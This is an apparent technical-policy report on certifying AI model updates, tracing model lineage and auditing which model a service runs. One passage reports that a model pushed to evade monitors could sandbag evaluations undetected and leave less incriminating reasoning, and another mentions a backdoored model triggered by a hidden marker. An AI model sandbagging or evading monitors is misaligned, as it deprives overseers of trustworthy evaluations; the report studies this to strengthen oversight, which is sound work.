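A screen with 250 prompts could catch a refresh that had fallen to Model A's 92% limit, but it couldn't show that a change belonged in the "log" tier, which allows a movement of only 2 points.

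The trials must also be independent. Asking 18 questions 100 times each gives 1,800 answers but covers only 18 situations. Testers can still give both versions the same prompts, and this usually helps. If a prompt is difficult for both, its difficulty mostly cancels out in the comparison, so a paired test often needs fewer trials than the table suggests.

If the new version produces no harmful responses at all, the test still leaves some uncertainty. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would get through 3,000 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time:

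0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. If people sent Model A 100,000 requests of this kind a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 harmful responses daily.

### False alarms and lucky passes

Model A's online-learning offshoot saves 50 checkpoints in less than two weeks. If none of them has changed in any way that matters and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

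1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

On average, two or three harmless checkpoints would go to a full evaluation. Dividing the 5% among the 50 tests gives each a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and brings the chance of any false alarm back below 5%. But the stricter test needs about 4,600 trials per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2% with the same 80% power. If the developer kept using 1,800 trials, the test would catch only about 27% of such rises.

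Another remedy is to retest a flagged checkpoint on new prompts. Two tests at the 5% level have a combined false-alarm rate of 0.25%, so the chance of a false alarm among 50 checkpoints falls to about 12%. But if each test detects 80% of real rises, only 64% will show up in both. The second test should therefore be larger than the first, which is practical because only a few checkpoints need it.

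These remedies reduce needless reviews, but a license exists mainly to prevent the opposite mistake, approving a version that has become worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish two rules that are easy to confuse:

- No detected harm: measured change + margin of error ≥ −tolerance
- Shown to be acceptable: measured change − margin of error ≥ −tolerance

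In one example, an update lowers a score by 20 points when the tolerance is 5, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. The first rule, which releases an update unless the test shows a drop larger than the tolerance, releases this one 56% of the time. The second, which releases an update only if the test shows that any drop is within the tolerance, releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less, because a larger margin of error makes harm harder to detect. A license should use the second rule, as Fibresolve's change control plan did.

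A developer who checks results as they arrive and stops as soon as they look good enough can also get a false approval. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions, right at the limit, and recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples. This method wrongly certified 33% of the updates instead of the intended 5%. With two "anytime-valid" bounds, which account for repeated checks, the error rates were 0.05% and 3.3%.

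### Why a test wears out

A developer that uses the same test for every refresh will gradually fit its models to the test, even if it never trains on the questions. Sunaryono found that the best-scoring of several candidates often got part of its score by luck. If the developer then designs more training around the prompts the model still fails, the score will rise further, but the model may hardly get better at refusing other dangerous requests.

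Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, to measure how often one would pass by luck. They tested each candidate at the 5% level. A developer that released any candidate that passed would have released a harmful one in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate data and testing only that one also kept the error rate near its target.

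The problem is harder over a series of updates, because each release determines which model the developer trains next. Usama and Qadir show that a shared test set remains valid as long as no decision about training or release has depended on it. After that, the developer needs fresh data or a correction that accounts for every sequence of choices it could have made. With four candidates at each of Model A's 12 refreshes, there are 4^12 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million.

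A simpler option is to keep some prompts from the developer. An outside tester could hold them, report only whether a version passed, and replace them regularly. Each time the prompts change, the tester should run both the approved version and the new one on them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or from harder prompts.

### Methods for certifying an update

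Several methods published in 2026 turn these ideas into complete procedures. The method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces human grading. The other three methods in the table come from researchers already introduced.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slice-by-slice test, Zhang and colleagues | At most a 5% chance of releasing a version that exceeds the tolerance on any listed group of cases | Fresh graded examples from every group |
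| Disagreement test, Balachandran | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a wrong verdict on whether average error has risen | Current requests, with human grading of some disagreements |
| Declared change envelope, Usama and Qadir | At most a 5% chance of certifying an update that changes too many decisions outside its declared scope | Requests outside the scope, with no human grading |
| BRIDGE gate, Sunaryono | Nothing about a single update, but a limit on the share of false improvements across many similar tasks | Existing graded data |

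These guarantees depend on the test cases being a fair sample of the cases that matter. The developer can change the 5% setting.

**No group worse off.** In Zhang and colleagues' method, the developer first lists the groups to test, such as languages or types of dangerous request, and sets a tolerance for each. The developer then uses development data to choose one candidate, and freezes it. The candidate and the approved version answer the same new examples, and the developer must show that the candidate is within the tolerance for every group. If it fails on one, the approved version stays in service, and another attempt needs new data.

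The developer can test each slice at the full 5% error rate instead of dividing the 5% among the slices. A harmful version is harmful on at least one slice, and it can be released only if it passes the test on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time. In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples in each, an update lowered the score on one slice by 2.2 points when the tolerance was 2. The strict rule released it in 2.6% of trials. A rule based only on the measured change released it in 41%, and a no-detected-harm rule, corrected for the number of slices, released it in 99.7%.

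The method needs a lot of data. When the researchers applied it to small networks that read handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even when further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. They had only 35–37 test examples per digit and allowed a loss of 3 percentage points. With 36 examples, their test has a margin of error of about 41 points, so the update would have had to score 38 points higher than the old model to pass. By their formula, about 31,000 examples per digit would be enough to give an update that is as good as the old model an 80% chance of passing. That estimate is conservative, and a more efficient test would need fewer examples, but a regulator that listed hundreds of slices would still need a very large set of graded answers.

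Balachandran notes that when two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than the share of cases where they disagree. Suppose the baseline and a refresh of Model A each receive 10,000 dangerous requests and make the same decision, to refuse or comply, on 9,950 of them. Their refusal rates on these requests differ by at most half a percentage point, and a person has to review only the 50 pairs of responses where they disagree.

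The procedure, called DISCERN, runs both versions on current requests and continuously updates an upper limit on the disagreement rate. If the limit falls below the tolerance, DISCERN certifies the update without any human grading. Otherwise, people grade a random sample of the disagreements until the procedure can either declare the update safe or raise an alarm. The developer must choose which cases to grade before knowing how they turned out. Giving priority to cases that users had complained about would invalidate the guarantee.

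With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of the acceptable updates needed no grading. The more difficult ones needed a median of 327 graded cases, compared with 2,906 when people graded every case. The procedure caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points, with no false alarms among 2,406 tests of updates that did no harm. Those results come from small classifiers, and on fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, the procedure caught about 92%.

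The experiments also show why an engineer's description of a change is a poor substitute for testing. Rounding the classifiers' weights to 4 bits had almost no effect, but another compression method lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

DISCERN can also spread one error budget over an unlimited series of updates. The developer could allow an error of 3% on the first update, a quarter of that on the second, a ninth of it on the third and so on, and the total would never exceed 5%. By the twelfth update, the amount of grading required has only a little more than doubled.

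**Changes only where the developer intended them.** A limit on overall disagreement can block a useful update, because a useful update is supposed to change some answers. In the news-filing experiment described earlier, news questions made up 8.9% of the total, and the update changed 23.7% of Qwen's answers to them. Those changes amount to 2.1% of all answers, so the update would exceed a 1% or 2% limit even if it had no side effects.

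Usama and Qadir avoid this problem by having the developer declare the update's scope, or "envelope", before training. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that it can't change the scope later. After training, the developer runs both versions on requests outside the scope and counts the decisions that changed. If it finds no changes, it needs 172 samples (the theoretical minimum is 149) to certify that the update changed at most 2% of decisions outside the scope. If 1% of those decisions have changed, it needs about 1,070 samples to certify the same limit.

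No ordinary LoRA update in the study passed, even with a limit of 5%. After the researchers added the penalty for departing from the old model's answers, the medical, legal and news-filing updates to both main models passed with 200–1,750 samples. They then retrained 13 other candidates, and 12 passed when tested on questions the researchers had set aside.

The method also works over several updates, though not indefinitely. After four updates with the penalty, 4.3% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes had changed. Adding the limits from the four separate certificates gave 12.0%, while comparing the last version directly with the first gave a limit of 5.2%. If the limit is 5% per update, the total reaches 100% after 20 updates and is no longer informative.

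Sunaryono's BRIDGE gate is useful for checking a developer's claim that a change has made something better. It divides the graded data into three parts, chooses the best candidate using two of them and tests it on the third. It does this three times, so that each part is used once as the test, then combines the results and resamples them 20,000 times. An update passes only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples.

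This is the stricter rule mentioned earlier, which cut false improvements to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. Other rules that kept choosing separate from testing had rates of 0–3%, so most of the benefit probably comes from that separation. However, after accepting an update, the gate chooses the final version again using all the data, so the version in use may not be one it tested.

BRIDGE wouldn't suit most of Model A's refreshes because it counts an unchanged score as a failure. If refusals were the measure, it would reject a refresh that improved coding but left refusals unchanged. It would be more useful for checking a claim that a new filter is better than the old one. Nobody has shown that the same settings work for language models.

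### What no certificate covers

All four methods average over cases, so they protect poorly against rare, severe behavior. If an update caused a model that had never given usable instructions for making a pathogen to give them in response to one in 1,000 requests, the change would be well within Balachandran's tolerance of 1 point. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. That many trials would require an automated grader, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

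Random sampling also doesn't resemble an attack, because an attacker looks for one prompt that works and then uses it repeatedly. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor measure of the danger. For severe hazards, experts still need to search a new version for failures. Finding one is strong evidence against the version, but finding none is much weaker evidence in its favor, and its value depends on how skilled the experts were and how long they tried.

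An average can hide a serious change in a small group of cases. In one experiment by Usama and Qadir, an update changed only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the update's scope, but it changed about 90% of the model's answers about facts related to the ones it was meant to edit. The medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of decisions about unsafe prompts with or without their penalty, which made no measurable difference to refusals. A license should therefore set separate limits for refusals and for any group of cases where errors would be especially harmful.

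The certificates also work only for outputs that can be reduced to a clear decision. Open-ended chat failed even with a 10% limit, because rerunning the unchanged model altered the substance of more than 10% of its answers. Counting only whether a model refused or complied makes comparison possible but discards important information. If the baseline answered a question about explosives with vague generalities and the refresh answers it with working instructions, the test would record no disagreement, because both complied.

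The most serious gap is skills that the tests fail to draw out. A score on hacking tasks shows what a model did with particular prompts, tools and computation, and a better-equipped user may get more from it. If testers prompt both versions badly, both will fail the same tasks, and the disagreement test could certify the refresh without human grading. The same would happen with a model that misbehaves only when a hidden marker appears, like the one Betley, Tan and colleagues trained.

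A model might also hide a skill. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which testers often read for signs of deliberate underperformance. The experiment doesn't show that the model underperforms deliberately in ordinary tests. But a statistical comparison, however many trials it includes, can't distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that hides it.

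Certificates are still useful for routine checks. If they show that a refresh has barely changed ordinary refusals and errors, experts can spend their time on the few hazards where a single failure would matter.

### Which version the developer tested

These methods assume that the tested version is the one people will use. System cards, the reports of test results that developers publish with a release, show that people sometimes get a different version.

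The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's system card for o1 lists a near-final checkpoint and the version released on December 5, 2024. Between the two, OpenAI trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better, without changing the base model. It decided that its earlier frontier tests still applied, but warned that the performance of the model in use might vary slightly with system updates, the final weights and the system prompt.

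That decision may well have been right, but better instruction-following could affect safety, because a model that follows a complicated request more accurately might also follow a dangerous one more accurately. OpenAI could have checked by running both checkpoints on the same few thousand prompts, which would have cost far less than repeating the expert tests.

Scores can also vary without a new release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had revised some of GPT-6 Astra's published results. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the test run and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It said the revised figures were its best estimate of how the available model performs. A few points would be enough to move a refresh of Model A from "log" to "notify", so the license must specify the test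 conditions as well as the limit.

A developer that chooses the test conditions can influence the score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article found that most of the revisions favored Astra, although two scores for Anthropic's models also rose. In a test of dangerous skills, a developer might instead prefer the conditions that gave the lowest score.

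OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the interpretation of a result can change after release. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI revised the section on alignment to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A test built after training can't have influenced that training, so a good result is more convincing. The test loses this advantage once the developer uses its results to train the next version.

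The instructions given to a model can also affect its test results. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 gave mixed results compared with Mythos 5. The new model rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harm. The website result may not hold for a business that connects the model to its own product and writes a different system prompt.

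When two versions differ only in their safeguards, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, capability tests of the less restricted one, Mythos 5, are useful for both because they show what a user might do after getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Tests of the safeguards apply only to the version that has them.

Smaller developers usually report much less. Choi and colleagues examined a random sample of 198 descriptions of fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026. Of these, 73% included evaluation scores, but only three included results from more than one training run. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a published score was the best of several attempts.

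For each score that supports a license, the developer should record the complete system it tested, including the precision of the weights. If any part of the system changes between the last test and the release, the developer should compare the tested version with the final one before relying on the old score.

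## Tracing descent and checking which model is in service

To compare a tested version with a released one, a regulator has to know which file is which, and product names can't reliably identify them. OpenAI changed GPT-4o without renaming it, and Anthropic sells one set of weights as both Fable and Mythos. A regulator tracing Model A's 472 descendants needs an identifier calculated from the weights, a record of how each version was made, and ways to check that record when somebody disputes it.

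### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model. If two people get the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file. Suppose Model A has 500 billion weights stored in 16 bits each. The file takes up about a terabyte, but an inspector and a developer can confirm that their copies match by comparing 64 characters.

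However, any change to Model A's file, whether a single flipped bit or a month of further training, alters about half the bits of its hash. The hash of a harmless 8-bit copy is no more similar to the approved hash than the hash of an unrelated company's model is. A hash can therefore confirm that a file is the approved baseline, but it can't show whether a different file is related to that baseline.

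A large model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a signing tool lists each file with its hash in a manifest. The maker then signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Google (2023) explained that a tampered model will either fail the check or lead investigators back to whoever signed it. Google also warned that signatures have limits. A developer could secretly train a model on hacking manuals and still give it a valid signature.

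### What a lineage entry should contain

To show descent, the signed record has to name a model's parents and describe what the developer did to them. Suppose Model A's developer distills the fifth refresh into a smaller student with 20 billion weights, then rounds the student's weights to 4 bits. The register needs a separate entry for each step. The hashes and scores below are invented.

| Field | Distilled copy | 4-bit version of the distilled copy |
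| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash (shortened) | 7c1e… | b48d… |
| Parent whose weights it started from | A base model with 20 billion weights, e05a… | Distilled copy, 7c1e… |
| Parent whose answers it learned from | Model A, fifth refresh, 31f9… | None |
| Step | Training of all weights on the teacher's answers | Rounding from 16 bits to 4 |
| Data | 800,000 answers, about 2 billion tokens, with a hash of the dataset | 500 texts used to choose the rounding |
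| Compute | 2.4×10^20 operations for training, 2×10^21 for writing the answers | Under 10^17 operations |
| Dangerous requests refused (baseline 97%) | 95% | 94% |
| Hacking tasks solved (baseline 10%) | 4% | 4% |
| Signed by | The developer, with the date | The developer, with the date |

The compute field has two figures, one for generating the teacher's answers and one for training the student on them. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and the teacher is 25 times larger than the student, so generating the answers takes about eight times as much computation as training on them. A register that counted only the student's training would leave out most of the computation.

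The "step" field needs agreed terms. Afdideh and colleagues point out that "fine-tuning" can mean updating every weight, training only some layers or adding an adapter, and that the EU AI Act doesn't define it technically. An entry of just "fine-tuned" would leave an inspector unsure which files to examine.

Each entry should also include the hash of each parent's entry. If the developer later deleted an embarrassing test result from an old entry, that entry's hash would change and no longer match the one recorded in its descendants' entries. To hide the change, the developer would have to rewrite every later entry too, and anyone with an older copy of the register would notice.

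A record of this kind looks like a family tree until somebody merges two models. If the developer averages the weights of the fifth and eighth refreshes, the result has two parents, and because the eighth refresh descends from the fifth, two routes lead back to the fifth. Mathematicians call this structure a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from parent to child and no model can be its own ancestor. If every model were a merger of two others, a model could have as many as 1,024 ancestors ten generations back.

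Some research still treats model descent as a simple tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives every fine-tuned model exactly one parent and assumes that no generation is missing. Those assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but a regulator who relied on them could miss a dangerous descendant. If investigators found a hidden flaw in the eighth refresh, they would need to check every model linked to it by descent, including merged models named after a different parent.

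### Signing tools and AI bills of materials

Tools for signing models already exist. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalog. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them. By March 2026 the format's supporters had turned to adoption, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) set out maturity levels for companies that sign models.

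Automatic signing is convenient, but it protects a file only after upload. Nothing on a sharing site shows that the uploaded model matches what the developer meant to train, as OpenSSF acknowledges.

A bill of materials comes closer to a lineage entry. For ordinary software, it lists a program's components so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on an AI version, setting out minimum elements to add to the ordinary software list. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says it expects the list to change as the technology does. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet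 some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

Regulators could build a register from these parts without inventing much, but they lack a rule requiring anyone to fill it in and a way to detect false entries.

### Testing for shared weights

If a company claims to have trained a model from scratch and the regulator suspects that it copied Model A, the weights can provide very strong evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models began from separate random starting weights.

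The method relies on the arbitrary order of units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and swapping two of them together with their connections does not change any of the model's answers. Unit 7 in one model therefore has no particular resemblance to unit 7 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in their places, so a child model's unit 7 still resembles its parent's.

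The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. The result is a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the models were unrelated:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

With 99 shuffled copies, the test's p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version of the test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the original order reappears. For related models, it gave p-values too small for the computer to represent.

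The researchers compared the 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its ancestor was trained on. This exceeds the European Commission's one-third threshold, so a modifier could legally become a new provider while its model's origin remained obvious from the weights. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

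Anyone who knows about the basic test can defeat it by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches up the units by their activity before comparing them. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-weight Llama model in a smaller one. The test still detected that models were related after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as they should on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

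Both tests need the weights of both models, which an outsider won't have for a closed product. A positive result also doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or whether either was. For example, two customers who separately fine-tune Model A produce related models, even though neither model was derived from the other.

### Testing for similar answers

When investigators can reach a suspect model only through an online service, they have to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give short random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models. They count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. They infer descent only if the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

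They tested the method on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree cut the number needed to about 500 without losing accuracy.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. On the more varied of the two collections, choosing four controls at random made more than 90% of the reported relationships false. Two medical models can agree simply because both specialize in medicine, so an investigator needs medical controls to judge whether one descends from the other.

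*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model descends from a given source model by looking for inherited mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 on which the source consistently prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The suspected descendant then answers each question with the four options in four different orders, which gives 160 observations. In one example, a descendant chose the same answer as its source on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10.

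Stemma identified 87.8% of related model pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. Four older methods, including Nikolić and colleagues', identified 7–19%. Much of that gap came from comparing models through different prompt formats, which made the older methods less accurate. When every model received plain prompts, the best older method identified 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

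Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm an investigation. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from Model A. Stemma would find about 88 of them but also flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The 1% estimate is based on only about seven false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs. The Stemma researchers advise against enforcement action based on a score alone, and a sensible regulator would use a positive result as grounds for demanding the weights.

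Neither group tested its method against someone trying to hide a model's origin. Heavy retraining also weakens the signal. For merged models, a list of possible ancestors may be more useful than a single ancestor, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to produce such a list with a statistical guarantee.

### Distillation without copied weights

All these tests look for inherited weights or their effects, but distillation passes on abilities without copying weights. If a competitor trains its own base model on Model A's answers, the student's weights come from that base model. Zhu and colleagues count a teacher and such a student as independent. Stemma's benchmark assigns distilled models to the family of their base model, so Stemma's good results don't show whether it can find the teacher.

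To identify a student model's teacher, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take answers from several possible teachers and measure the probability the student assigns to each one. They then subtract the same measurement for an earlier checkpoint of the student. If training has raised the probability of one teacher's answers much more than the others', that teacher is the likely source.

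The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students tested, each of which had four possible teachers. Without the earlier checkpoint, the same measure of probability almost always failed, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. The method requires access to the student's probabilities, and a regulator would often have to order the developer to hand over the earlier checkpoint.

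*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only text to trace a student model to its teacher. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, counts short sequences such as "adjective, noun, verb", and compares the student's counts with each candidate teacher's. It adjusts for candidates whose writing resembles that of most other models.

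The researchers tested SCOUT on harder cases than newly trained students, using 12 public models whose ancestors had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and which other people had since trained further. SCOUT correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the original teacher for all 12, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right on mathematics, but at most four on conversation. When the earlier checkpoint used for comparison had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, that method got only three right on mathematics, because the comparison subtracted the evidence of that learning.

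The 12 models come from only two distilled parents and one teacher, so SCOUT's perfect score may not hold for other models. SCOUT also can't identify a teacher that the investigator hasn't included as a candidate. Jang and colleagues caution that a verdict of "none" means only that the current text doesn't point clearly to any candidate. Successive versions of one model may write too similarly to tell apart, so the method might show that a student learned from Model A without showing whether the teacher was the approved baseline or the seventh refresh.

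The table compares the methods.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Other requirements | Errors in the researchers' own tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence test, Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights of the possible relative | None in 210 pairs |
| Provenance test, Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens for 500–3,000 prompts | Well-chosen control models | 5–10% of reported links false, 10–20% of real ones missed |
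| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Text answers to 160 queries | Probabilities from the source model | 12% of links missed at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint, Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities for the teachers' answers | An earlier checkpoint and a list of possible teachers | None for 19 students |
| SCOUT, Jang and colleagues | Text answers | A list of possible teachers | None for 12 later descendants |

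### Checking the training records

These tests can expose a hidden relationship, but they can't confirm the rest of a lineage entry, such as what data the developer used. Two proposals from 2023 address that. The first, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would have developers keep the training code, the sequence of data and regular snapshots of the weights. Inspectors would check whether the logs from a sample of chips fit the declared training runs, which could also expose a large undeclared run.

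*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker that certain data produced certain weights. One of the paper's techniques works because a model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well. If the records show a batch of biology papers just before a snapshot, the snapshot should be noticeably better at predicting those papers. The developer also commits to its random seed before training, so it can't search afterward for a seed that makes a false record look right.

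The most direct check is to rerun part of the training. The checker loads one snapshot, repeats the recorded steps and sees whether the result matches the next snapshot. If a share f of the segments between snapshots is false and the checker reruns k at random, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of training segments are false, rerunning 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a developer hiding a small amount of training would need to falsify only one segment, which could hold enough harmful examples to undo a model's refusal training. If there are 1,000 segments, rerunning ten at random would find the false one 1% of the time.

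More recent methods aim to make such checks more thorough with less effort. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of the model's behavior with occasional reruns. Liu and Sharma tested the method on training runs for models of 100 million to 2 billion weights and report little extra work for the developer. The checker can test whether the training included or left out a particular piece of data, and repeating the checks raises the chance of rejecting a false record.

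*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do, which is close to the position of Model A's 40 customers. In one test on a 7-billion-weight model, the company sealed its records before the checker drew ten steps at random. The first seven matched, and the checker stopped at the eighth, having rerun 34 steps in total. Besides the weights, the records have to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators and the exact place in the data, because nobody can restart training from the middle without them.

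Rerunning a developer's training may not reproduce the model exactly, even if the developer was honest. *OVIG* (2026) explains that different chips add up numbers in different orders, and the rounding errors accumulate. The checker then has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change among them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this problem with software that gives identical results on different makers' hardware and feeds in the same tokens in the same order, whatever the size of the cluster. A checker can then compare hashes. However, the developer has to plan for this before training starts, so it won't help with a model that already exists.

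### Whether the served model is the approved one

An honest register still doesn't show which model answers the public. A company could register the approved baseline and quietly serve a cheaper 4-bit copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from outside. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the online service, and counts how many characters match, position by position, when comparing two answers. The measure of difference is

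average match within the trusted answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected typical cases of quantization or watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) 77% of the time. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but that difference probably matters little for safety.

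In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. At the 1% error level they used, they would expect less than one failure by chance. Each audit cost under $1. Some services differed from the published model as much as a different model would. The test can't identify the cause, which could be compression, a modified model or a mistake in the settings. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, though the researchers report that no company saw the results before publication.

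Later methods are designed to detect subtler substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that compares each answer with many from a trusted copy of the model. The test was better than two older ones at detecting hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, but none of the three reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the models.

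A company might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which no single answer would reveal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries an auditor needs as

queries ≈ ln(1 ÷ chance of missing it) ÷ (share of requests diverted × chance that a diverted answer looks different)

If 10% of requests are diverted to a 4-bit copy and a diverted answer has a 42% chance of looking different, it takes about 72 queries to reduce the chance of missing the substitution to 5%. The 42% came from a prompt that allows many possible answers. With a more predictable prompt, the figure fell to 6%, barely above the false alarm rate, and the substitution was effectively undetectable.

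*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the different settings that honest companies use. Its audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. The audit wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time, and in 13 of 16 settings it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Running it daily on Model A for 90 days would cost a regulator about $14 in fees. If the audits were independent, all seven in a week would miss a 10% substitution that lasted the whole week less than 0.1% of the time. But the regulator could also face about six false alarms over the 90 days, and following them up would cost far more than the tests.

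Equality tests check only whether two models are the same. Usama and Qadir point out that every useful update is supposed to fail them, and a changed system prompt may fail them too. A regulator could first use the test to check that the service is running the registered version, and then look up that version's own test results. For a closed model, somebody also has to keep a trusted copy for comparison. The developer should therefore have to keep each registered version available to auditors while it is in use and for some time afterward.

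A customer may buy access to Model A from a reseller that has no contract with the model's developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether such "shadow" services provide the models they advertise. A license that binds only the developer gives the regulator no authority over these resellers.

### Proof from the hardware

Statistical audits can only show that a substitution is likely or unlikely, but a regulator can get firmer evidence if the company cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) has the company and the auditor use the same random seed. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but with a shared seed the auditor's copy should produce almost exactly the same text, so even small deviations are noticeable.

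In principle, a company could attach to every answer a mathematical proof that the approved weights produced it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by a small image model, and they consider such methods far too slow for large language models.

Hardware attestation is more practical. The company runs the model in a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. When the weights load, the chip calculates their hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The regulator checks the signature and looks up the hash in the register. At two gigabytes a second, hashing Model A's terabyte would take about eight minutes, which is acceptable when a server starts but not for each answer.

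*Real Money, Fake Models* mentions research that evaluated this approach for checking online services. In a related idea, chips would sign occasional snapshots of the weights during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to five years away.

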